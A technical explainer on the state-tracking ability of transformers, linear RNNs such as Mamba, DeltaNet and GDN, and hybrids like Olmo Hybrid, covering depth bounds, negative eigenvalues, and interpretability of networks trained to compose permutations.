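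The difficult part is reducing the counts to remainders. An MLP block that stores the remainder of every possible count needs more units as the text gets longer. Liu and colleagues note that units with a periodic function, such as a sine, would solve this, but ordinary transformers do not have them. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) instead uses the positions in the text as a lookup table. Each position computes its own remainder by finding the nearest multiple of 3 at or before it and counting the positions since. A position that has counted 17 flips then attends to position 17 and copies the remainder stored there. Such a position always exists, because the count cannot exceed the number of tokens read. The method takes seven layers and works for any divisor.

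Liu and colleagues extend the constant-depth result to all solvable automata by building the Krohn–Rhodes cascade out of layers. In their general bound for an automaton with $q$ states, the depth grows roughly as $q^2 \log q$, and the width can grow exponentially in $q$ or faster. Some automata need much smaller networks. One example is a walker on a line of cells who moves left or right and stays put when a wall blocks the way. Adding up all the moves can give the wrong position, because the walls block some of them. But a network that finds the walker's latest visit to a wall has to add up only the moves since then. With a small change to the architecture, two layers can do this for a line of any length.

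### Pointer doubling

Chains of references allow the same kind of saving. Take a program with eight assignments:

```
a = 5; b = a; c = b; d = c; e = d; f = e; g = f; h = g
```

Getting from `h` to 5 takes eight hops. A network that follows the chain one link at a time reads the first hop from the line `h = g`, then needs seven more lookups, each of which depends on the one before. In *pointer doubling*, every variable simultaneously replaces its pointer with the pointer of the variable it points to.

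| Variable | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
| Round 1 | 5 | 5 | a | b | c | d | e | f |
| Round 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | a | b | c | d |
| Round 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The pointer of `h` reaches one hop at the start, then two, four and eight, so $k$ hops take about $\log_2 k$ rounds. This works like the associative scan, except that each position reads from where its pointer leads instead of from a fixed distance back, so irrelevant lines in between make no difference.

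If the program reassigns variables, the pointers must point to lines rather than names. In the earlier program `a = 1`, `b = a`, `a = 2`, the second line must point to the first so that the later change to `a` does not affect `b`.

A decoder-only transformer, in which each position attends only to earlier ones, can use pointer doubling on these programs because every line refers to an earlier line. If the lines were in reverse order, as they could be in a set of definitions where order does not matter, `h = g` would come first, and information about `g` from later lines could not reach it.

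### Following k hops

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) study pointer following without variables. An *induction head* is an attention head that finds the previous occurrence of the current token and retrieves the token that followed it. The *k-hop* task repeats this step $k$ times. In the string `baebcabebdea`, the last token is `a`. The previous `a` is followed by `b`, so the one-hop answer is `b`. The last `b` before that one is followed by `c`, so the two-hop answer is `c`. There is no earlier `c`, so a third hop has no answer.

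They prove that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough, with one head per layer and vectors whose size does not depend on $k$ or on the length of the text. Five layers are therefore enough for eight hops, and six for 16. They then trained networks of two to six layers on strings of 100 tokens, with up to 16 hops. As the formula predicts, the six-layer networks did well up to 16 hops, the five-layer ones up to eight and the four-layer ones up to four. The attention patterns also resembled the intermediate pointers of the construction. Trained networks rarely match a construction this closely, though the task used an alphabet of only four letters.

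The proof that fewer layers cannot work depends on a conjecture about *massively parallel computation*, a model in which many machines with small memories exchange messages in rounds. Sanford and colleagues show that such machines can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its depth. According to the conjecture, the machines need about $\log N$ rounds to distinguish one ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of $N/2$. If that is true, the k-hop task requires a depth proportional to $\log k$, provided that the number of hops grows as some power of the text's length, up to the square root, and that the size of the vectors times the number of heads grows more slowly than $k$. A model that has thousands of numbers per position and fails beyond 20 hops is far from this regime. *Fast attention mechanisms* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the correspondence with parallel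 machines is also loose, because simulating a transformer on $N$ tokens may take up to $N^2$ machines.

Recurrent networks cannot imitate pointer doubling, since they read the text once with a limited memory. Sanford and colleagues prove, without relying on a conjecture, that a recurrent network needs either at least $k$ layers or a state whose size grows at least as $N/k^6$. They obtain similar bounds for several alternatives to standard attention that require less computation, and show that a one-layer transformer of small width needs at least $k$ tokens of chain of thought. The factor $k^6$ weakens these bounds quickly as $k$ grows. For a million tokens and ten hops, $N/k^6$ is 1, so the bound excludes almost nothing.

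### Depth that grows with the logarithm of length

The scan of Liu and colleagues needs different weights for each input length, special position codes, and a transformer without a residual stream. Merrill and Sabharwal remove these conditions. They use a *looped transformer*, which runs the same block of layers repeatedly. They prove that for every finite automaton, one set of weights works at all lengths. For an input of $n$ tokens, a block of eight layers runs $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times and nine more layers follow, which makes 89 layers for 1,000 tokens. If each length may have its own weights, $4 \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough, or 45 for 1,000 tokens.

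One can also read the second formula backwards, to find what a given depth guarantees. With 32 layers, as in many small language models, suitable weights exist for any automaton on up to 64 tokens. With 80 layers, they exist for up to 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and about 440,000, which leave out the rounding up.)

To compare these figures with what training achieves, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences from A5 and recorded the last position at which accuracy was still at least 95 percent. For the best run at each size, they fitted

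$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8 , \qquad n = 7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7 ,$$

where $d$ is the number of layers at a width of 512, and $w$ is the width at a depth of six layers. About five extra layers doubled the length a network could handle, while doubling the width added about seven tokens. Theory predicts this contrast: unless TC0 = NC1, a network of fixed depth would need a width that grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. The slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is also close to the 4 of the construction, but this is weak evidence that the networks use that construction. By the fitted line, 24 layers handle about 310 tokens. The construction guarantees 16. Training evidently found something more economical, so the guaranteed lengths say little about where a real model will fail.

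Merrill and Sabharwal also apply doubling to graphs, where a node can have many outgoing links. There is a path of at most $2^{l+1}$ steps from $i$ to $j$ if, for some node $k$, there are paths of at most $2^l$ steps from $i$ to $k$ and from $k$ to $j$. The network checks all triples of nodes in parallel, and 32 layers, a realistic depth, suffice for 128 nodes. But every triple needs its own blank token, so the input is unrealistically long, at more than two million tokens for 128 nodes.

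All these methods depend on summarizing many updates in about as much space as one. This is always possible when the set of states is fixed. If the updates multiply matrices of arbitrary whole numbers, the entries keep growing, and Merrill and Sabharwal leave open whether logarithmic depth is enough. Logarithmic depth is almost certainly not enough for some problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, because otherwise every problem solvable in polynomial time could be solved in parallel with only a small number of rounds.

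### Function composition without a conjecture

The limits on depth so far rest on unproved conjectures. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove one that does not. Their task is to apply $L$ functions in a row, each given in the prompt as a table of values. From the second function on, each lookup also requires a number from a query:

$$i_1 = z_1(i_0), \quad i_2 = z_2(w_1, i_1), \quad \dots, \quad i_L = z_L(w_{L-1}, i_{L-1}) .$$

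The prompt lists the tables from last to first, then the starting value $i_0$, and finally the query $w$. A decoder-only transformer with $L+1$ layers can solve this with a small width, but one with $L$ layers needs a width that grows as a power of the prompt length.

This is consistent with pointer doubling, which would need only about $\log_2 L$ rounds, because the lookups here depend on a query that comes after the tables. An entry in the table for $z_1$ can see the earlier table for $z_2$, but where its value leads next depends on $w_1$, which comes later. The entry would have to store an answer for every possible $w_1$, and a narrow vector has no room for them. An *encoder*, a transformer whose positions also see later ones, can pass the query back to the tables, so it solves the task in a number of layers proportional to $\log L$. In the k-hop task, by contrast, earlier positions already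 have the information they need to prepare their part of the chain in advance.

The proof treats the prompt as a row of players who each hold one part of it. In each layer, a player can collect short messages from the players before it, but those players learn nothing from it. Chen and colleagues show that after every layer, many different tables are still indistinguishable to the later players, so the last player cannot determine which answer is right. The argument depends on information flowing in only one direction. A comparable bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity that theorists have sought for decades.

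For real models the numbers are out of reach. The bound applies when

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}} ,$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the size of their vectors and $p$ the number of bits per value. With 32 heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 16 bits, the left side is 65,536. Even for two layers, the prompt would then need at least $2^{4096}$ tokens. An earlier result in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) has a similar gap. It shows that a single layer cannot reliably compose two functions, but only if their domain is larger than the number of parameters in the layer. The same paper reports language models that make mistakes on very small composition problems, which its theorem cannot explain.

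### Whether training finds the constructions

Training may not find any of these constructions, and a network that solves the task may not use one. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers of up to 16 layers on 19 automata, with sequences of 100 updates. For every automaton, including those for A5 and S5, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99 percent accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Training was unstable, though, and some networks got worse after they had begun to succeed.

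Their results on parity point to the weakness of counting. The networks had trained on sequences in which about half the bits were 1, and their accuracy fell as the share of ones moved away from a half. An MLP block that has learned from examples which counts are odd has not learned the answer for counts that were rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences, even when the researchers shifted the position codes during training so that the longer sequences contained no new positions. A recurrent network trained on the same task stayed 100 percent accurate throughout.

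## Theory and tests of recurrent models

A recurrent model updates its state at every token, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text. What it can track depends on what a single step can do. Swapping two variables, for example, requires a step that exchanges two parts of the state. Several popular linear RNNs can't do this, because their steps can only scale each number in the state and add something to it.

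### Fixed and diagonal matrices

In the linear recurrence $h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$, the *transition matrix* $A_i$ determines what happens to the old content. Expanding the recurrence gives

$$h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \left( A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1} \right) B_j x_j .$$

Threshold circuits can add up all the terms in constant depth, so the remaining question is whether they can also compute the matrix products. Merrill and colleagues prove that they can for two common designs. S4, an early state-space model, uses the same matrix $A$ at every token, so the product over ten tokens is $A^{10}$, and TC0 circuits can compute powers of a matrix of fixed size. Mamba's matrices depend on the token but are diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier. Their products reduce to multiplying ordinary numbers, which TC0 circuits can also do. Therefore, if TC0 ≠ NC1, neither design can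 solve the S5 word problem with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision.

Diagonal matrices have the same product in any order, but the result of composing permutations depends on their order. The proof also covers any set of matrices that one shared change of coordinates makes diagonal. Earlier work had claimed that linear state-space models can simulate any RNN, but that argument allowed an unlimited number of layers.

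Two simple changes can remove this limitation. The first is to apply a nonlinear function to the state at every step, but this turns the model back into an ordinary RNN, which is hard to train in parallel. Mamba applies its nonlinearity to a layer's output, outside the recurrence, so it still has the limitation. The second is to let each token determine a full matrix that updates the state. The state can then have one coordinate for each situation to be tracked, with a 1 in the current one and 0 elsewhere, and each matrix moves the 1 to its new place. One such layer can simulate any finite automaton. An associative scan can still multiply the matrices in parallel, but full matrices take a lot of memory and computation, since a state of 1,000 numbers needs a million matrix entries at every token.

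### Layers needed at each length

Merrill and colleagues tested these predictions on A5 and two soluble groups of the same size, addition modulo 60 and a group in which the order of updates matters. The networks had to output the combined effect of all updates so far at every position, which gives more feedback in training than a single final answer. For each sequence length, the researchers recorded the fewest layers with which a network got more than 90 percent of the sequences entirely right.

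An ordinary RNN and a linear RNN with full, token-dependent matrices needed only one layer for all three groups, regardless of sequence length. For the two groups where the order of updates matters, Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences got longer. Transformers needed at least as many layers as S4 and Mamba, and often more.

The theory predicts this growth for A5, but not for the soluble group, which threshold circuits can handle at constant depth. The experiment therefore shows that these architectures have trouble with ordered updates, but not that the barrier between TC0 and NC1 is the reason. Merrill and colleagues offer two explanations for the soluble case. The architectures may be unable to express a constant-depth solution, since each may cover only part of TC0, or they may be able to express one that training does not find.

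### Parity and the sign of the multiplier

For Mamba, later work supports the first explanation, because the model has trouble even with reporting whether a long string of ones contains an odd number of them, a much simpler task than reordering objects. Its multipliers have the form $e^{-c}$ with $c > 0$, so they always lie between 0 and 1. If the model multiplies a number in its state by 0.5 and adds 1 at each token, that number goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2. The steps eventually become too small for the number format to represent, and from then on the state is the same after an odd and an even number of ones. A multiplier of exactly 1 would keep a running total instead, but the total would eventually outgrow any fixed number of bits, and a later layer would still have to reduce it modulo 2.

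A negative multiplier solves the problem. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, give the recurrence

$$h_t = \begin{cases} h_{t-1} & \text{if } x_t = 0 \\ 1 - h_{t-1} & \text{if } x_t = 1 \end{cases}$$

starting from $h_0 = 0$. For the input 1011 the state is 1, 1, 0, 1, which is the parity after each bit. The state never grows, and no layer has to compute a remainder.

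For matrices, the *eigenvalues* correspond to the multiplier. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that stays on the same line. Sarrof and colleagues had already proved that diagonal models with only positive multipliers can solve all aperiodic problems at finite precision, but not parity. Grazzi and colleagues extend the parity result to all linear RNNs, showing that a model can solve parity at every length only if at least one layer has a transition matrix with a negative or complex eigenvalue. Counting modulo 3 also requires matrices that are not triangular, which rules out diagonal models with real multipliers, even if some are negative.

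Grazzi and colleagues tested this by training diagonal models on parity with sequences of up to 40 bits and evaluating them on lengths from 40 to 256. Models with multipliers between 0 and 1 did no better than guessing, while those with the range extended to between −1 and 1 reached a perfect score. The change adds almost no overhead. They also pretrained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with the extended range. These did about as well on general text as the originals, and the modified version of DeltaNet, which is GDN without the gate $\alpha_t$, predicted code and mathematics better than the original.

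### A swap is a reflection

DeltaNet's transition matrix is $I - \beta kk^\top$, where $k$ is a vector of length 1. Its eigenvalues are $1 - \beta$ in the direction of $k$ and 1 in every direction at right angles to it. To swap places $i$ and $j$, set

$$\beta = 2, \qquad k = \frac{e_i - e_j}{\sqrt{2}} ,$$

where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in place $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Restricted to the two places, the matrix is

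$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - 2 \cdot \frac{1}{2} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

which exchanges them. All other places stay as they were. Geometrically, this is a reflection in the mirror formed by all states in which the two places have equal contents.

With the same $k$ and a smaller $\beta$, the two places move towards each other or only part of the way past. If they start with the values 5 and 1, the results are:

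| $\beta$ | Place $i$ | Place $j$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | −4 |

Each step multiplies the difference between the two values by $1 - \beta$. If $\beta$ cannot exceed 1, the difference never changes sign, so the values never swap places. When $\beta = 1$, both places hold the average, and no later step can recover which value was where.

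DeltaNet's state is a matrix, so each place can hold a row of numbers instead of a single value. If the three rows contain codes for apple, book and coin, using reflections to swap rows 1 and 2 and then rows 2 and 3 changes the order to book, coin, apple. The model sets the value vector to zero at these steps so that it writes nothing new.

A single layer of this kind can track any number of objects as they are swapped in a text of any length, as long as each token stands for one swap. This includes the S5 word problem if each reordering is written as a series of swaps.

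### Several reflections per token

When a token stands for a whole reordering, one reflection may not be enough. A turn of three objects (231) takes two swaps: first the last two places, then the first two. Moving five objects around a ring takes four. Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, therefore give each token $n_h$ transition matrices of the DeltaNet type and multiply them:

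$$A_i = \prod_{j=1}^{n_h} \left( I - \beta_{i,j}\, k_{i,j} k_{i,j}^\top \right) .$$

With $\beta$ between 0 and 2, one layer can track any reorderings that each move at most $n_h + 1$ objects. Two reflections in different mirrors make a rotation, which has complex eigenvalues even though each reflection has only real ones. A rotation by a third of a circle, for example, lets the layer count modulo 3. The steps must use different keys, because two steps with the same key merge into one, and two identical reflections cancel.

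The DeltaNet update can also be interpreted as learning, because it is a single step of gradient descent on the squared error between the value stored under $k$ and the new value $v$, with $\beta$ as the step size. At $\beta = 1$, the step removes the error completely, and at $\beta = 2$, it overshoots and leaves an equal error in the opposite direction. DeltaProduct takes $n_h$ such steps per token, each with its own key and value. The implementation runs DeltaNet on a sequence $n_h$ times as long and keeps every $n_h$-th output, so the running time grows in proportion to $n_h$. None of the factors can lengthen a vector, so their product cannot either, which keeps the state from exploding over long texts.

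Siems and colleagues trained these models on S3, S4, A5 and S5 with sequences of 128 updates and tested them on longer ones. Using more factors per token improved accuracy on the longer sequences. For S3, the model needed only one layer with two factors, but three layers with one factor. The paper proves that two layers are enough with one factor, so training did not find the most efficient solution, as was also the case with transformers. In the proof, the first layer keeps separate parities for turns and flips, and the second applies one reflection of the plane at each token.

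Nobody knew how much extra layers could improve state tracking in DeltaNet with only one factor per token until a later proof showed that GDN with $\beta$ up to 2 covers all four levels of the hierarchy in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*.

### The dispute over non-negative eigenvalues

Many GDN models keep $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so their eigenvalues are never negative. The theorem of Grazzi and colleagues implies that such models cannot solve parity, but *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* constructs one that does. The paper argues that the two results are compatible because the earlier proof assumes exact multiplication, whereas the counterexample uses rounding.

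The counterexample stores every number as a multiple of 1/25. At each token, it uses $\beta = 1$ and $k = \tfrac{1}{5}(-3, 4)$, which gives

$$A = I - kk^\top = \frac{1}{25} \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 12 \\ 12 & 9 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Suppose the state is $(9, 8)$ in units of 1/25. The first entry of the next state is the sum of $16 \times 9 / 25 = 5.76$ and $12 \times 8 / 25 = 3.84$, which round to 6 and 4. The second is the sum of 4.32 and 2.88, which round to 4 and 3, so the new state is $(10, 7)$. After another token, the entries are $6.4 + 3.36$ and $4.8 + 2.52$, which round to $6 + 3$ and $5 + 3$, so the state returns to $(9, 8)$. The state alternates between these two values forever, and a later layer can read the parity from the difference between the entries, which is 1 for $(9, 8)$ and 3 for $(10, 7)$.

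In exact arithmetic, the first token would move the state to $(9.6, 7.2)$, where it would stay. The alternation also depends on rounding each product separately. If the model rounded only their sum, the state $(10, 7)$ would become $(9.76, 7.32)$, which rounds back to $(10, 7)$, so the alternation would stop. Graphics processors commonly add products at higher precision before rounding, so this construction may not work on real hardware. The paper also gives a version for numbers with two decimal places and notes that other details of the arithmetic matter. For example, counting modulo a fixed number would be easy if numbers that grow too large wrapped around to zero.

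Exact arithmetic leaves a different loophole, because matrices with no negative eigenvalues can have a product that rotates. The paper's example is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Both factors have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but applying their product six times returns every vector to its starting point. A model that uses one factor for the token `a` and the other for `b` can determine whether `ab` has occurred an even number of times in a string such as `abababab`. If one token can trigger both factors, as in DeltaProduct, the model can solve parity itself. But GDN cannot use these two matrices, because they lengthen some vectors and GDN's matrices never do.

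The rounding construction proves that suitable weights exist under one kind of arithmetic. Training may never produce similar weights, and in the parity experiment, diagonal models without negative multipliers stayed at chance. However, GDN models with $\beta$ of at most 1 learned the benchmark's soluble problems and kept working at much greater lengths. Their performance at those lengths does not by itself show whether they rely on rounding. Testing that would require examining their states, or changing the number format and seeing whether accuracy drops.

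The table shows where these results put recurrent models in the hierarchy of four levels.

| Model | Arithmetic | Word problems it can solve at every length |
|---|---|---|
| S4 and Mamba | logarithmic precision | at most the soluble ones, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| diagonal, no negative multipliers | finite precision, exact products | the aperiodic ones |
| GDN, $\beta \le 1$ | fixed precision, with rounding | all aperiodic ones and some soluble ones; the upper limit is unknown |
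| GDN, $\beta \le 2$ | fixed precision | all |

GDN can implement a flip-flop because it can either overwrite a stored row or leave it unchanged. A stack of flip-flops can solve any aperiodic problem, so the aperiodic part of the third row does not depend on a rounding trick.

### Olmo Hybrid

Large models rarely use recurrence alone. *Hybrid* models mix recurrent layers with attention layers, and *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled comparison with a transformer so far. It compares Olmo 3 7B, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, with a hybrid version. Three quarters of the layers in Olmo 3 7B use *sliding-window attention*, which reaches back only 4,096 tokens. The team replaced these with GDN layers that allow $\beta$ up to 2, so that three GDN layers alternate with one layer of full attention. They trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion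 tokens with nearly the same recipe as the transformer. The two models are similar in size, at 7.0 and 6.8 billion parameters.

The paper proves that a hybrid can solve some problems that neither a transformer nor a pure GDN model can. For example, a program might swap the variables `a` and `c` several times and then read `bits[a]`, where `bits` is a long list of zeros and ones. The model has to track the swaps to find the value of `a`, then look up that position in the list. A transformer fails at the tracking, and a pure GDN model fails at the lookup.

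The hybrid learned faster. It matched the transformer's score on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with 49 percent fewer training tokens, and its prediction loss on web text with 35 percent fewer. The benchmark results after the main training phase were mixed:

| Test | Olmo 3, main phase | Hybrid, main phase | Olmo 3, second phase | Hybrid, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
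| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science questions, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

On code, the hybrid was behind after the main phase and led by less than a point after the second phase, which used a smaller set of selected data. One would expect its advantage to be largest on code, because running programs is the standard example of hard state tracking. Its gain on exam questions is larger, though few of these can require anything like tracking swaps. Merrill and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that greater expressive power can speed up learning even on unrelated tasks. The 7-billion-parameter comparison does not test that argument directly, because it has no version with $\beta$ capped at 1. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, two other large hybrids, use GDN layers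 without negative eigenvalues.

The hybrid's clearest advantage is on long texts. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and use information in long inputs, Olmo 3 scored 70.9 at 64,000 tokens and the hybrid 85.0. More than half of the difference comes from how the team adapted the hybrid to long inputs; with Olmo 3's method, it scored 76.9. The comparison also favours the hybrid because the layers it replaced could not use text outside their window, while a recurrent state can carry information any distance. At 4,000 tokens, where the window covers almost everything, Olmo 3 was ahead by 95.8 to 92.8.

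### Gains in ordinary text

Benchmarks do not show which predictions improve. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares the probabilities that the two Olmo models assigned to each actual next token in the same texts, which ranged from books and news to Python and HTML. The difference in log-probability is measured in nats. A difference of 0.01 nats in the hybrid's favor means that its probability was about 1 percent higher than the transformer's.

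In prose, the hybrid led by 0.0384 nats on content words, such as nouns and main verbs, and by 0.0238 on function words, such as prepositions and pronouns. The contrast remained after the researchers controlled for word frequency, difficulty and several other factors. In all types of text, the hybrid's lead was larger on opening brackets than on closing ones. When a token completed a sequence repeated from earlier in the text, the lead shrank as the sequence got longer and almost vanished for long ones.

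Li and Merrill's explanation is that content words depend on the state of the discourse. For example, "reading glasses" is a more likely continuation of "Mary grabbed her" if Mary has just been given a book. Repeated phrases and closing brackets depend on earlier text that attention can look up. A simpler explanation also fits the pattern. There are far more possible nouns than prepositions, so any better model has more room to improve on nouns. Li and Merrill prove a version of this themselves, showing that once the word class is known, further information can reduce the loss by at most the logarithm of the number of words in the class.

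They also ran controlled tests, with 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler between a cue and the token that depends on it. In one, the text introduces a man and a woman with different jobs, and the model later has to choose "he" or "she" to refer to the person with one of those jobs. In another, the text links two entities to different attributes and asks which entity has a given attribute. The hybrid did better than the transformer on both, but worse at closing a bracket or tag opened earlier in the text.

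Li and Merrill call the second test entity tracking, but both tests only require a model to bind and recall information that doesn't change after it is introduced. The hybrid's success therefore provides little evidence about the advantage that the theory describes, which concerns long series of ordered changes. At intermediate distances, the transformer fell below chance on the entity test. This suggests a systematic bias toward the wrong entity, which is a different problem from being unable to compose updates.

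### The cost in recall

A transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text, while a recurrent model has to fit everything into a state of fixed size. In Olmo Hybrid, the state of one GDN layer takes about 1 megabyte at any text length. One of the sliding-window layers it replaced takes 16 megabytes, and a memory-saving form of full attention takes 128 megabytes over 32,000 tokens.

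The small state limits how many facts a layer can store without interference. Each GDN head in Olmo Hybrid uses 96-dimensional keys, so at most 96 keys can be orthogonal to one another. With more keys than that, some overlap, and writing under one disturbs what the head has stored under others. This interference is a serious problem when a model has to repeat an arbitrary name or phrase from many pages earlier, though it matters little for a program with five variables.

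Li and Merrill measured this effect in three smaller models with a billion parameters each: a transformer, a hybrid, and a pure GDN model without attention. Averaged over all tokens, the transformer and the GDN model were about equal late in training. On tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, the GDN model was 0.10 to 0.20 nats worse than the other two, which means it gave the correct token a probability about 10 to 18 percent lower. The hybrid copied nearly as well as the transformer, even though only a quarter of its layers use attention. On content words that did not repeat an earlier sequence, the GDN model did better than the transformer, and the hybrid did best. Li and Merrill had chosen the ten word classes in this comparison because the larger hybrid did best on them, so the smaller hybrid's lead there is partly a result of the selection. This selection does not affect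 the results on repeated sequences.

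## Controlled experiments: transformers trained to compose permutations

A 12-layer transformer could compose long sequences of permutations using an associative scan, but the proofs don't show whether transformers learn to do this through training. Li and colleagues trained transformers on this task and examined how they solved it. The networks had learned mechanisms that resemble the scan. Some used such a mechanism for the whole problem, while others first determined whether the final permutation was odd or even and used a scan for the rest.

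### The task and the networks

The data consist of a million different sequences of 100 permutations, both for three objects and for five. Li and colleagues trained on 90 percent of them and kept the rest for analysis. Most of the experiments start from Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 layers that had already learned to predict ordinary text, and train it further with 20 passes over the permutation data. At every position, the network has to name the arrangement that the updates so far have produced. The loss adds up its errors at all positions,

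$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{100} \log p(s_t \mid a_1 \dots a_t) ,$$

where $a_t$ is the update at position $t$ and $s_t$ is the state after it. Memorizing whole sequences would not help, since even three objects allow more than $10^{77}$ sequences of this length.

### Predictions for four algorithms

Li and colleagues predicted the probing and patching results that each of four algorithms would produce. Their main tool is *prefix patching*, which restores the clean vectors at positions 1 to $t$ after a chosen layer to find how large $t$ must be to recover the clean answer. Before the first layer, $t = 1$ is enough, because the clean and corrupted sequences differ only in the first permutation. Deeper in the network, the altered permutation has already affected later positions, so patching position 1 alone is no longer enough.

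Suppose a network runs the scan on eight updates. After one round, position 2 holds the product of the first two updates, and the final answer depends on the first update only through that product, so the patch has to reach position 2. It has to reach position 4 after two rounds and position 8, which already holds the answer, after three. If the network applied updates one at a time, the patch would have to cover only three positions after three layers.

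| Algorithm | Positions a patch must cover | States a probe can read after layer $l$, out of 100 | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | one more with each layer | $l$ | improves with the state probe or stays at chance |
| Constant depth | one at first, then all of them after a fixed layer | all, after a fixed layer | perfect after a fixed layer |
| Associative scan | twice as many with each layer | $2^l$, up to 100 | improves with the state probe or stays at chance |
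| Parity first, then a scan | twice as many with each layer if the two answers have the same parity; all of them from an early layer on if not | $2^l$, up to 100 | perfect after an early layer |

A 12-layer network that is highly accurate at 100 updates cannot be using the sequential algorithm. The constant-depth method is more plausible for three objects, where counting flips and signed turns is enough.

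### Two kinds of trained network

The patching results fell into two clusters, both for three objects and for five. One cluster matched the associative scan and the other matched the parity-first algorithm. Probing grouped the networks the same way as patching in every case. Two runs that differed only in the order of the training data could end up in different clusters. Li and colleagues found no sign of the constant-depth method, even for three objects, so training did not produce the kind of solution that could have worked at any length.

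Other measurements are consistent with this. When Li and colleagues replaced the vector at a single position with zeros, almost any position mattered in the early layers. In deeper layers, the positions that mattered were further apart, as expected if each one summarizes a longer stretch. In scan networks, the attention from the last position also spread out into a tree. The tree had redundant and crossing branches, even though the plots showed only connections with an attention weight above 0.95. Li and colleagues suspect that several trees lie on top of one another. They also retrained each probe on ten different subsets of the data, and its accuracy varied by less than 0.1 percentage points.

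None of this proves that the networks run a scan. The patching pattern shows how the effect of the first permutation travels to the end of the sequence, and any method that passes this effect along in increasingly long jumps would produce a similar pattern. The probes test for the running state and its parity, but a scan also computes products of updates from the middle of the sequence, which distinguishes it from other methods. After three rounds, for example, position 64 should hold the combined effect of updates 57 to 64. A stronger test would replace that product with a different one and check whether the final arrangement changes accordingly.

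### How the parity-first algorithm works

The eight updates in the scan example are 213, 231, 132, 231, 312, 321, 213 and 132. Five are odd, so the final arrangement must be odd, which leaves 132, 213 and 321. To determine which of the three is correct, the network combines neighbouring updates in rounds, like a scan.

Attention heads in the early layers, called *parity heads*, appear to count the odd updates. They attend almost exclusively to odd permutations. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. The table lists the three highest scores in a network of each type.

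| Network | Scores of the top three heads, in percent |
|---|---|
| Three objects, parity first | 90.1, 86.4, 67.1 |
| Three objects, scan | 3.3, 3.0, 2.0 |
| Five objects, parity first | 83.6, 80.6, 50.3 |
| Five objects, scan | 5.9, 3.8, 3.2 |

Some parity heads specialize in one part of the sequence. For example, one responds to odd permutations near the middle and another to those near the end. This division would keep each head's count small, which may help because an averaging head has trouble distinguishing 50 odd updates from 51.

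Probes show that the three-object networks compute parity separately from the rest of the arrangement. Around layer 2, a probe gives the correct arrangement a probability of one third, as expected if it could detect only the parity. Patching gives a slightly later estimate for the parity, layers 3 to 5, and also shows that the network uses it. Once every position has its own copy of the parity, restoring earlier positions cannot correct the copy at the last one, and the network outputs an arrangement with the wrong parity.

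Near the final layer, the vectors for the six arrangements of three objects form a triangular prism. The even arrangements are at the corners of one triangle and the odd ones at the corners of a parallel triangle, so each edge between the triangles pairs an even arrangement with an odd one. One direction encodes parity, and two others encode which pair the arrangement belongs to. Li and colleagues found the prism in all the parity-first networks for three objects, but the pairs differed from network to network.

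This variation is limited, because there are only six ways to pair three even arrangements with three odd ones. Three of these pairings group the arrangements by the position of one particular object, and the other three group them by which object is in one particular position. In the example from the paper, the pairs are 123 and 213, 312 and 132, and 231 and 321. The third digit is the same within each pair, so each pair corresponds to one position of the third object. That position and the parity together determine where the other two objects are.

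When the vectors of a five-object network are projected onto three directions, they are again symmetric with respect to parity. They form four clusters according to the position of the digit 1, with positions 4 and 5 sharing a cluster. Even the parity and the exact position of one object would leave 12 possible arrangements, so the remaining information must lie in other directions.

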